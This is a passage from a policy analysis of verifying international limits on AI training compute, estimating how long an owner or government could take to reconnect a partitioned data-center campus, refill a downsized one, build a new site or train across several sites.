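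The idea goes back to a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set" of chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that each chip in a fixed set would exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. The chips would check for tampering and shut down if they found any. But chips in large clusters fail regularly, so operators would need a secure way to admit replacements. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips by moving the limit into the network equipment, where inspectors can see it but the owner can also access it.

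### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a bandwidth limit on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. They trained two small language models and ran other models that generated text, images and video, while a program on each server recorded the traffic.

| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
| --- | --- |
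| Training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Generating text | about 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | bursts of about 700 kB/s |

Training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would have let all the inference through except when a model was first loading. A form of training designed to communicate less still exceeded that limit. Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit of 125 kilobytes per second would also have blocked the image generator.

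Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their limit on only four GPUs. They estimate that a busy rack of 72 accelerators serving DeepSeek's R1 model would need about 1.4 MB/s, so the limit that suited their cluster would be too low for a commercial one. It could be raised enough to allow this and still be far below the roughly 100 GB/s needed to train the same model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also call their system "trivially spoofable". The monitoring program ran on the operator's own machines, and they expect that an average developer could make it report false figures. It took samples only every 15 seconds, so an operator could time short bursts of traffic to avoid some of the alarms. They present the system as a way for companies to build confidence within one country, and say it needs much stronger security before anyone relies on it against a government.

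Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem because generating the model's attempts at tasks takes little more bandwidth than serving customers. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* notes that companies can do this work in data centers in different parts of the United States. On the example campus, an owner who already had a suitable pretrained model might spread the rest of the small run (7.5 days' work if reinforcement learning is half the total) over all ten parts without reconnecting them.

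A strict limit would make this harder, because the accelerators generating the attempts need fresh copies of the model as it improves. Sending a trillion-parameter model, which takes up two terabytes, over a 1 MB/s link would take 23 days. But if the agreement let owners exceed the limit to load models, they could use the same exception to send the updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would stop reinforcement learning, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. A partition is therefore more reliable against pretraining than against the later stages of training.

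### What would the owner have to put back?

Large fabrics arrange their switches in layers. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure*, a manual for a common type of fabric, describes three layers. Leaf switches connect to the servers, spine switches connect the leaf switches, and core switches connect the spine switches. The simplest way to partition a campus is to disable or remove the core switches and leave the other two layers in place.

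No published account says how long it takes to undo a partition, so the times in this table are rough assumptions.

| What separates the parts | To buy | To install | To test | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software bandwidth limit | Nothing | New settings on the servers | A short trial run | Hours |
| Switch settings | Nothing | The old configuration | Links between parts | A day or two |
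| Missing cables and optics | Cables and transceivers, unless stored | Hundreds to tens of thousands of links | Every new link under load | Days to four weeks |
| Missing core switches | Switches, unless the owner has spares | Switches, power and cables | Switches and links | Weeks, or months if the owner must order them |
| Separate fabrics under separate control | A new joining layer, perhaps new fiber routes | The above, plus shared addresses and software | The whole campus | Months |

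**Software limits.** Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers would need a couple of person-weeks to install a simple monitor and limiter. An engineer could switch it off in minutes. *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that the same two nodes exchanged either 3.19 GB/s or about 392 GB/s, depending only on their settings. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that ordinary network management software could enforce a limit securely. Other parties could install their own hardware, such as the taps designed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). These taps record what enters and leaves a data center but would not stop the accelerators inside from training together.

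**Switch settings.** An engineer can disable the ports that lead to the core layer and re-enable them just as easily. Scher and Thiergart suggest using equipment with a physical switch between a slow mode and a fast one, so that cameras could show when someone moved it. This would help with detection but add almost nothing to the restoration time. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a country could break such an arrangement very easily after a change of government policy, and compare this to the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. They also see the flexibility as an advantage, because the parties could restore the connections if large training runs became safe.

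Some campuses could use software to reverse even a break in the fiber path. *FastReChain* (2025) describes how Google put optical switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another, between blocks of its Jupiter data center network so it could rewire them quickly. On such a campus, inspectors might find no working path between two parts, even though every fiber was in place and a command could connect the parts.

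**Cables and optics.** To create a longer delay, the owner could remove the cables between the parts and the transceivers at each end, which convert electrical signals to light. The number of links depends on the design. In the fabric that Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes for a gigawatt cluster, the layer below the top has about 4.5 times the bandwidth of its connections to the top layer. With that ratio, and 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for each accelerator, the example campus would need:

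1. 400,000 × 400 Gb/s = 160 million Gb/s for all the accelerators.
2. 160 million ÷ 4.5 = about 36 million Gb/s between the parts and the top layer.
3. 36 million ÷ 800 Gb/s per link = about 44,000 links.

Assuming a technician needs 15 minutes to connect and check each link, the job would take about 11,000 hours of work, or 14 days for a hundred technicians working eight hours a day. A government that wanted to finish sooner could send 500. Patch panels, boards where technicians can change connections without pulling new cable, would also speed up the work. *Minimal Rewiring*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, reports that panels between blocks of switches let Google expand a network while it was carrying traffic.

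An owner could reconnect the parts with far fewer links. Each part can average its own corrections over its internal fabric and exchange only the result with the other nine. For a trillion-parameter model, the result is two terabytes. Twenty 800 Gb/s links per part, or 200 in all, would complete the exchange in about two seconds, compared with roughly ten for a training step. Seven technicians could connect 200 links in a day. O'Gara and colleagues describe a covert version, in which a few compromised devices pass averaged corrections between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The owner would still need software for the two-stage exchange, and a fault on any of the few links could delay the entire run. But Meta is already adapting its software for training across distant data centers, so other parties should assume that the owner of a large campus could have the necessary software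 ready.

**Core switches.** Restoring all 44,000 links would take about 100 of the large switches Meta uses for its top layer, which have up to 432 ports each. The shortcut would take one. Removing the core switches therefore gains little time if the owner has even a few spares or can borrow some from another network. It would also be hard to stop the owner from buying more. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) lists three models of a smaller, 64-port switch, based on chips from Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA. Counting 360,000 surplus accelerators is much easier than finding one hidden switch.

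**Separate fabrics under separate control.** The parts could instead belong to different operators, each with its own staff, passwords and network. A company trying to break out would then need the other operators to cooperate. The host government could order them to, so this separation works much better against a rogue company than against that government, unless some of the operators answer to another country.

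The parts might also use different network technology. This would slow the owner down but need not be a permanent barrier, since the top layer of Meta's network joins two different types of fabric. The slowest physical work would probably be laying fiber between buildings, if they had never shared any or if the agreement had required the owner to dig it up.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss a stricter separation that would leave the cables connected. Each chip would have a secure identity and could exchange data with at most a set number of others, and only a trusted authority could raise that limit. If other parties shared that authority, the owner would have to defeat the chips' protection before training at full scale. It is unclear how long that would take. The few devices connecting the parts would again be a weakness, because the owner might need to compromise only those.

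### How long does it take to get a large fabric working?

Connecting the cables is only part of the job, because the network must also be tested. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by the AI company Imbue, describes in unusual detail how the company installed and tested a new network for 4,088 H100s. The network had 320 switches and more than 12,000 connections, any one of which could slow down an entire training run.

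A design error in the top layer had also partitioned the cluster into eight networks with no path between them. Imbue and the data center's staff had to rewire it, then check every connection against the new design. When the links began carrying heavy traffic, many ports failed or kept cutting out. Once about a tenth of the fabric was having problems, the network could no longer reliably route data around the faults. Staff cleaned and reseated the connectors, disabled the transceivers that still failed, and waited for replacements. Engineers then sent as much data as possible through every port at once, which crashed some of the switches. One of Imbue's later tests could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a problem.

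Imbue doesn't say how long the rewiring or the whole commissioning took, only that it went from setting up the cluster to having a trained model within a few months. The example campus has about 100 times as many accelerators as Imbue's cluster. If a tenth of its 44,000 new links failed at first, technicians would have to repair 4,400, compared with only about 20 if the operator took the shortcut.

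In other ways, the owner of a partitioned campus would have an easier job than Imbue. The parts would already be working, and the owner would know how the whole campus had been wired. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's manual, engineers make a spreadsheet showing where each end of every cable goes before they connect a new cluster. The owner could skip this step if they had kept the old spreadsheet. They could also rehearse the tests inside one part while complying with the agreement.

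Training also would not have to wait for a perfect network. Imbue ran jobs on 100 to 200 of its 511 machines while repairs continued. Faulty links typically reduced training to between 60 and 80 percent of the expected speed. An owner in a hurry might accept that for a few days, since the whole campus at 60 percent would still be six times as fast as one part. However, a dead switch in the upper layers of the network could cut the speed to less than a tenth.

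Meta's experience gives a rough idea of the time needed for larger changes. Meta (2025) reports that in 2022 its training jobs typically ran on 128 GPUs, in clusters that already connected about 4,000. Within a few weeks, it had to expand the jobs to 2,000 GPUs and then to 4,000. No rewiring was involved, but a single slow GPU could hold back all the others, and failures that were tolerable in small jobs could now stop the whole job. Companies have much more experience with large jobs today, so this step should take less time.

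Meta later emptied five neighbouring data centers and turned them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months". According to Converge Digest, the work required digging new fiber trenches, quadrupling network capacity and designing robots to move racks. A partitioned campus would already have its racks in place, so reconnecting it should be faster unless the parts had never shared fiber. Months is therefore a reasonable guess if the parts have separate network fabrics, but reconnection should take less time if only cables are missing.

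### The effect on the example campus

Fourteen days is a plausible restoration time if the owner has removed the cables and has replacements on hand. It allows either for a large crew to restore every link or for a small one to connect a few hundred and spend most of the time testing. Suppose that one of the ten parts trains in the meantime and that the others join it on day 14:

1. In 14 days, the one part does 1.4 full-campus days of work.
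2. The small run then needs another 13.6 days on the whole campus, so the breakout time is 27.6 days, or about 28.
3. The large run needs another 148.6 days, so its breakout time is 162.6 days, or about 163.

The partition adds about 13 days to each run compared with a grandfathered campus. The table shows the effect of other restoration times, and of joining the parts one at a time at a steady pace instead of all at the end.

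| Restoration time | Small run, parts join at the end | Small run, parts join gradually | Large run, parts join at the end | Large run, parts join gradually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 18 days | 17 days | 153 days | 152 days |
| 14 days | 28 days | 22 days | 163 days | 157 days |
| 60 days | 69 days | 41 days | 204 days | 180 days |

If other parties needed 30 days to notice the violation, a 14-day restoration would give them no warning of the small run and up to 133 days' warning of the large one. A 60-day restoration would give them 11 to 39 days' warning of the small run and 150 to 174 days' warning of the large one.

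A 60-day restoration time is harder to justify, however. It would take that long only if the owner had no spare core switches, cables or transceivers and could not get the few needed for the shortcut. Digging trenches for new fiber could also take 60 days, but many campuses will already have fiber between their buildings. For ten large parts with the fiber still in the ground, a cautious negotiator should assume a restoration time closer to three days than to 60.

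Smaller parts would make the shortcut much less useful. If the owner had to divide the campus into pods of 128 accelerators, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, it would have 3,125 pods. At 20 links per pod, the owner would have to connect 62,500 links, compared with 200 for a campus divided into ten parts. At 15 minutes a link, 100 technicians would need about 20 days, not including testing.

Small pods would also stop the owner from finishing the small run on a single part. If the campus were split into ten parts, one part could finish that run in 150 days, while a pod of 128 accelerators would need about 128 years. The pods could still serve customers, but the owner could no longer do even the medium-sized training that a facility cap of 40,000 accelerators allows, and would probably want something in return.

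## How quickly could a downsized campus be refilled?

To bring the example campus under the cap by downsizing, the owner would remove 360,000 of its 400,000 accelerators. Returning to full-scale training would require installing the same number again, or 5,000 racks at 72 accelerators per rack. On a partitioned campus, the accelerators are still in their halls and only have to be reconnected. How long it takes to refill a downsized campus depends largely on what happened to the chips after they were removed.

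### Where do the removed chips go?

An agreement could let the owner keep the chips in a sealed store on the campus, or require the owner to hand them to another party, spread them over smaller sites or destroy them.

| Fate of the chips | Steps before installation can begin | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored on site under seal | Break the seals, inspect the racks, wheel them back | Almost none |
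| Held by another party | Get the custodian to return them, or seize them, then truck them back | The custodian, if the owner cannot reach the warehouse |
| Dispersed to smaller sites | Shut the racks down, drain the coolant, disconnect them, truck them back | Lost service at the smaller sites |
| Destroyed | Find a seller, wait for production, take delivery | Supply |

**Storage on site.** A broken seal would alert inspectors, but the seal would not slow the owner down. The delay depends more on what the agreement counts as removal. If the owner only had to unplug the racks and could leave them in the halls, technicians could probably switch them back on in about two weeks, the time it takes to rejoin a partitioned campus. Drafters could get a much longer delay by requiring the owner to take the racks apart, store the accelerators and scrap the rest, because rebuilding 5,000 racks is factory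 work. Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips at Abilene, reported in *From the Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had tripled its manufacturing sites in a year to increase its rack output fourfold.

Foreign guards at a warehouse in the owner's country could not stop its government from sending police to seize the chips. A warehouse abroad would be safer, as it was for the low-enriched uranium Iran shipped to Russia. But the custodian might badly want to use the chips, whereas Russia had no such desire for the uranium. The 360,000 accelerators are equivalent to 900,000 H100s, about 11 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, and no American president would send them to China. A neutral country with little spare electricity would be a better choice because it could not run the chips.

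The owner could disperse the chips to nine other sites, each just within the cap, where they would stay in use and in good repair. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need 720 megawatts of power elsewhere, which could take years to find. If the owner instead split them into clusters small enough to escape monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each cluster could hold only six of the example's chips. That would produce 60,000 clusters, far too many to inspect.

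Bringing the racks back from nine sites would take about 500 truckloads, assuming ten racks to a truck, or fewer than six a day over three months. Transport would therefore not be the slowest step. Disconnecting the racks would take longer, but the owner would already know that they work.

Destroying chips is the only option that forces the owner to buy new ones, and it is by far the most expensive. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of that campus at $31.2 billion. An empty building with power but no chips costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Roughly two-thirds of the investment is therefore in equipment, nine-tenths of which the owner would have to scrap.

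### How fast can crews install accelerators?

Once the racks arrive, the remaining steps are much the same for stored and new chips:

1. Crews wheel each rack into position and connect it to the power supply.
2. They attach the coolant pipes, fill them and check for leaks.
3. They plug the rack into the network fabric.
4. Engineers run the accelerators at full load for some days, a step called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before the training run starts.
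5. Technicians replace whatever failed, and engineers test larger and larger groups together.

These steps can overlap. Oracle said in March 2026 that it now worked on several phases of a site in parallel and had cut the time from rack delivery to first revenue by 60 percent over several months. Testing time varies a great deal. In September 2025, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors that a customer had accepted a "giant data hall" after one week of tests, when testing could have taken a couple of months (transcript in AllMind AI's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). Ellison called this extraordinary, so a week is better treated as the fast end of the range.

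The best-known speed record belongs to xAI's Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA (2024) announced that xAI built it, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days and began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Some accounts overstate what xAI did in those 19 days. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* credits NVIDIA's chief executive with saying that xAI set up all 100,000 GPUs in that time. NVIDIA's announcement says only that training had started by then, and xAI could have started on a small part of the cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that 25,000 GPUs were online on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September.

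xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. But the same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, which is 62 more than the 122 days for the first phase and the 92 for the second combined. Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. The 92 days may leave out a gap between the two phases.

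The newer gigawatt campuses are better guides because they use the same generation of chips as the example. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs across all its sites between June and August 2026, including 131,000 at Abilene. The Abilene deliveries raised the finished share of that campus from the 42 percent reported in Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) to 75 percent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates from a company filing and satellite images that xAI's Colossus 2 campus grew from 110,000 accelerators in October 2025 to 440,000 in June 2026.

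The last column below shows how long 360,000 accelerators would take at each pace.

| Build-out | Accelerators added | Days | Per day | Time for 360,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, August to September 2024 | 75,000 | 22 | 3,400 | 106 days |
| Colossus 1 doubling, xAI's figure | 100,000 | 92 | 1,090 | 331 days |
| Colossus 1 doubling, Epoch AI's dates | 100,000 | 168 | 600 | 605 days |
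| Colossus 2, October 2025 to June 2026 | 330,000 | 239 | 1,380 | 261 days |
| Abilene, June to August 2026 | 131,000 | 92 | 1,420 | 253 days |
| All Oracle sites, June to August 2026 | 300,000 | 92 | 3,260 | 110 days |

The worked example assumes that the owner refills the campus in 90 days, which means installing 4,000 accelerators (56 racks) a day. No known build-out has sustained that rate at one site. The closest is the three-week burst at Colossus 1, where xAI brought 75,000 GPUs online, or 53 racks a day at 64 GPUs per rack. Even that figure may overstate how fast xAI installed the racks, since Epoch AI's dates show when the GPUs came online, and many racks could already have been in the hall without power.

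However, the crews at Abilene and Colossus 2 often had to wait for buildings to be finished or for Nvidia to ship chips. The owner of a downsized campus would have every hall ready and, if it had stored the chips, every rack in a warehouse. Epoch AI judges that three months was enough to fill Abilene's first building with 50,000 accelerators. The example's missing chips would fill about seven such buildings, so crews working at that pace in all seven at once would finish in 90 days. The owner would need slightly more installers than Oracle used at all its sites last summer. A government in a hurry could probably find them, so a cautious negotiator could fairly assume 90 days, even though that schedule is ambitious.

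Training could start before the last rack is installed. According to Constellation Research, Oracle told investors on 10 September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, where two of the eight buildings were still undelivered. In the example, each accelerator therefore joins the run as soon as it is installed.

### What do intact power and cooling save?

Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, started construction in June 2024 (Crusoe, 2025), and Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational that September. An owner refilling a downsized campus would skip the first 12 of those 15 months because the building would already exist.

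Other gigawatt sites also show that building a replacement is usually much slower than refilling a downsized campus. At Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, the first seven buildings opened about 16 months after land clearing, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Even xAI's Colossus 1 reused an existing building, a former Electrolux factory. The fastest facility, however, took only about four months, according to Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

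Developers wait longest for power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of data centers in different countries and found that the time needed to get power mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. A downsized campus would keep its grid connection, which is the hardest part of the site to obtain.

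Drafters could take this advantage away by also requiring the owner to remove transformers and cooling equipment. There is little evidence on how long it would take to restore them. gentic.news reports that xAI got a 150-megawatt substation in 97 days instead of the usual two and a half years. The example campus would need about six times that capacity.

Cooling seems easier to replace. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers, enough for about 110,000 accelerators, at that site less than six months after xAI bought it. At that ratio, the example's missing chips would need nearly 400 chillers. At Colossus 1, workers removed some chillers in the autumn of 2025 while installing cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working capacity fell by about a quarter and recovered within two months, but the new equipment was already arriving as the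 old equipment left.

An owner might also find a way around a missing substation. For Colossus 2, xAI used a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It rented many of the turbines rather than wait for new ones. Abilene has its own gas turbines. An agreement that required removing transformers but did not cover generators might delay a return to full-scale training by much less than its drafters expected.

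Crews can install racks while electricians rebuild the substation, so the slower job sets the restoration time. Stripping out the power equipment would therefore add a lot of delay if the chips are in storage and can return in 90 days, but little if the owner has destroyed them and must wait a year for new ones. A cheaper alternative might be to give the unused grid capacity to other customers. The owner would then have to cut off factories or homes to get it back, which a government could order but would find hard to hide.

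### Do stored chips lose their value?

Stored chips age, but probably not fast enough to help the other parties much. Constellation Research quotes Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, as saying that GPUs whose contracts ended last summer went for 20 percent more than before, and that most were at least four years old. Those chips had been running for years, with technicians on hand to replace any that failed. Chips in a dry warehouse would wear less, but faults could go unnoticed until someone switched them on. Pumps, seals and coolant hoses might deteriorate sooner than the chips, especially if inspectors' tamper seals prevented maintenance, as they did at Yongbyon.

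If a tenth of the stored accelerators never worked again, the restored campus would have 91 percent of its old capacity, and the large run would take about 205 days instead of 191. Decay alone would cause a substantial delay only after most of the chips had failed.

Stored chips become obsolete because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 1.48 million H100-equivalents on 672 megawatts at a site next to Abilene by late 2027, about 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt as at the original campus. A company competing for customers might no longer want the old chips. But the relevant measure for a breakout is their total FLOP per second, which doesn't change in storage.

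The number of chips an owner has to install depends heavily on their type. New Carlisle's first seven buildings hold nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to only about 300,000 H100s. Replacing the example's missing capacity would take 1.5 million Trainium2 chips or 360,000 recent Nvidia chips. If the next generation did twice as much work per chip, 180,000 would be enough, and crews working at Abilene's pace could install them in about four months instead of eight. An inspector who counted chips or racks without checking their type could badly misjudge how close a site was to full capacity.

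### How long would replacements take?

Published lead times for new accelerators differ widely. *The AI Compute Backlog Is Deeper*, by the commentator longyield, says the wait for GPUs has grown from 12 weeks to between 36 and 52. VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin* quotes 8 to 12 weeks for servers with Nvidia's B300 chip. Neither is a strong source, and VRLA Tech sells such hardware. The two figures may also describe different purchases. A supplier with a few dozen servers in stock can ship them within weeks, but an order for 360,000 accelerators would exceed everything Oracle delivered last summer.

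Chip production has little slack for an extra order of that size. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes rising demand in 2026 for wafers made with N3, an advanced manufacturing process that Nvidia's new Rubin chips and the latest chips from Google and Amazon all need. In *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), TrendForce expected the older Blackwell chips to make up 71 percent of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026, partly because of supply chain changes. Even with spare capacity, a new order takes time to fill. Epoch AI notes that companies usually sell finished chips weeks or months after suppliers make the main components.

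The example assumes that replacements arrive after 365 days, close to the top of longyield's range. That is reasonable for a company at the back of the queue, but too long for a government that can move a company to the front or take chips that other buyers have already ordered. If the United States redirected deliveries on the scale of Oracle's, it could collect 360,000 accelerators in about 110 days. Destroying chips would then cost an American owner a great deal of money but give other countries little more warning than storing them would.

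China would find it harder to refill a campus because it gets far fewer new chips. If both countries destroyed the same number, the United States could replace its share much sooner. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to demand limits on chip production, or auditors at the factories as in Plan A, before agreeing to destroy anything. Under such controls, a year could be too short an estimate, because the owner might be unable to buy replacement chips at all.

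### The effect on the example campus

With stored chips and a steady 90-day refill, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The campus starts at a tenth of its full capacity and gains another hundredth each day.
2. By day 46 it has done 15 full-campus days of work, which completes the small run. Little more than half of the accelerators are working by then.
3. By day 90 it has done 49.5 full-campus days. The large run needs another 100.5, so its breakout time is about 191 days.

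With destroyed chips and replacements that all start work on day 365, the result is quite different:

1. The tenth of the campus that the cap allows does 0.1 full-campus days of work each day. It completes the small run on day 150, when the replacements are still seven months away.
2. If the owner wants the large run instead, the capped part does 36.5 full-campus days of work in the first year. The remaining 113.5 take the refilled campus until day 479.

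The table adds some of the variations discussed above. The 14 days to retrieve chips, 30 days to divert the first deliveries and 180 days to restore power are assumptions.

| What the owner has to undo | Return of the missing capacity | Small run | Large run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racks unplugged but left in the halls | All on day 14 | 28 days | 163 days |
| Chips stored on site | Steadily over 90 days | 46 days | 191 days |
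| Chips seized from a custodian or recalled from other sites | 14 days to retrieve them, then steadily over 90 days | 57 days | 203 days |
| Chips destroyed, replacements diverted from other buyers | 30 days' wait, then steadily over 110 days | 73 days | 227 days |
| Chips stored, power equipment removed | All on day 180 | 150 days | 312 days |
| Chips destroyed, replacements ordered normally | All on day 365 | 150 days | 479 days |

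The estimates for stored chips do not depend much on how quickly the chips are installed. If the owner could refill the campus in 45 days, the small run would take 34 days and the large one 170. If the refill took about 250 days, as it would at Abilene's pace, the runs would take 68 and 263 days. If the removed chips had been destroyed, newer replacements could shorten the large run. If the owner used all the original power for hardware like that planned next to Abilene, the refilled campus would have 1.7 times its old capacity and would finish the run on day 432 instead of day 479.

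The permitted accelerators alone could finish the small run in 150 days, so delaying the return of the missing capacity beyond that would slow only larger runs. Parties worried about the small run would do better to lower the cap. Halving the number of permitted accelerators would lengthen the small run to 300 days if the replacements took a year.

After two years of the algorithmic progress assumed earlier, an owner who had stored the removed chips would need about 49 days for the large run. An owner who had destroyed the chips could finish the run using only the capped part, long before the first replacement chips arrived.

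## What could a party do without restoring the campus?

An owner who had destroyed the surplus chips and ordered replacements in the normal way would need 479 days to complete the large run on a refilled campus. A government might finish sooner by building a new site, spreading the run over several sites that each comply with the cap, or training for longer on the permitted accelerators. Other parties can get no more warning than the time the fastest route takes. The negotiators with Iran had the same problem with secret enrichment plants, which their one-year estimate left out.

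### Building a new site

Finke takes two build times from Epoch AI, about four months for the fastest frontier facility completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Both seem less worrying when examined closely.

The four-month facility is Colossus 1. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI had 100,000 H100s online there 131 days after starting work. But xAI was converting an existing factory, and the site had only 139 megawatts of computing equipment at that point. The site's capacity exactly matched the example's cap, so a party could build one like it without exceeding the cap, and would gain a tenth of the example campus's capacity.

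The 12-month figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt, including cooling, the following February, a year after land clearing began, but it was late. Epoch AI later recorded 239 megawatts of computing equipment there in January 2026, 490 in April and 946 in June. A gigawatt with cooling corresponds to about 770 megawatts of computing equipment, so xAI probably took between 13 and 15.5 months, even with an existing building next to the land it cleared. Meta's Prometheus campus, which Epoch AI had expected to reach a gigawatt in May 2026, was also late, and its November figure of 676 megawatts of computing equipment probably still falls short.

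Most developers are slower than xAI. In the appendix to their Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report how long 20 large American sites took to go from the start of the project to a first working phase. Sites with their own power supply took 13 months on average, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. For a typical new 100-megawatt site, they raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues for grid connections have grown and Epoch AI's sample may favor unusually fast projects. They allow another year to bring the whole site online. These are commercial timelines, and a government in a hurry could waive permits and take equipment from other projects, so a cautious negotiator should plan for xAI's pace or slightly faster.

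Suppose the owner of a downsized campus built a copy of Colossus 2 at the speed xAI achieved. The capped part could start the large run, and engineers could copy the half-trained model to the new site once that was faster:

1. For the first 233 days, the capped part works alone and does 23 full-campus days of work.
2. The new site then opens with 28 percent of the example campus's capacity and does 47 more by day 402.
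3. Its capacity doubles, and it does another 39 by day 472.
4. The site doubles again, to 111 percent of the example campus, and finishes the remaining 41 in 37 days.

The breakout time is about 509 days. If xAI's 12-month plan had worked and the whole site had opened on day 365, the breakout time would have been 479 days, the same as for refilling the old campus after a year's wait for chips. Making a campus take much longer than a year to restore therefore adds little to an agreement, since the owner could build another in that time. The small run is unaffected, because the capped part finishes it on day 150.

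A party might not have to start from bare land. Dozens of large sites are under construction, and an agreement that caps only working sites could leave their empty halls standing. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If a government could fill a whole unfinished campus in that time, which is optimistic, it would complete the large run on day 285. Removing the transformers from the old campus seemed to delay that run to day 312, but using the unfinished campus would shorten the delay by 27 days. Drafters would therefore have to treat unfinished sites like finished ones.

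Either kind of new site needs as many chips as the old campus did. A party that kept its surplus chips in a warehouse can use those, but one that destroyed them has to get new ones, and controls on chip production would slow it down wherever it planned to install them.

### Several sites, one run

A facility cap limits the size of each site but not the number of sites a party may have. Ten sites with 40,000 accelerators each have the same total capacity as the example campus. If they could work on one run without losing efficiency, they would finish the small run in 15 days and the large one in 150, without moving any chips.

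The United States would have many sites to choose from. In Epoch AI's data, more than 20 American sites had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026, and at least seven of them belonged to Google. If every one were cut down to the cap, the sites would still have more than 2 million H100-equivalents in total, twice the capacity of the example campus. The same data list only one Chinese site of that size, Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, so China's negotiators would have good reason to ask what happens between sites as well as inside them.

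How well distant sites can train together depends on who runs them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that combine their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet. The large companies are far ahead. By mid-2025 they had already trained several frontier models, including versions of Google's Gemini, across multiple data centers.

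AI developers are now trying to train single models across sites that are farther apart and have slower connections. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind system for doing this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, and the model did as well on standard language tests as one trained at a single site. It was about an eightieth the size of the trillion-parameter model assumed in earlier examples, so the run was well below frontier scale. But suppliers expect more demand for training across distant sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link AI clusters in different regions.

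So far, developers have been able to enlarge single sites, which is easier than training across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicted that companies would first enlarge single sites to several gigawatts. They have been doing so, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A facility cap would prevent this expansion beyond the cap, giving companies a strong commercial reason to get better at training across sites, even if they did not intend to break the agreement.

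Projects that pool computers over the internet lag much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time. The example campus could do that much work in 25 minutes. The internet runs were growing about twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so at those rates the internet projects would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten still put the largest such run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

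The lag is reassuring only if the agreement targets frontier-sized runs. The internet projects had already come within a factor of two of the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training across sites is less efficient. Epoch AI cites research in which dividing a run among eight groups of chips had the same effect as losing a third of the computation, so developers would need 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. With the same loss, ten large sites would need about 23 days for the small run and 225 for the large one. These estimates are rough because the research used much smaller models, and a company with fast private fiber between its sites might lose less.

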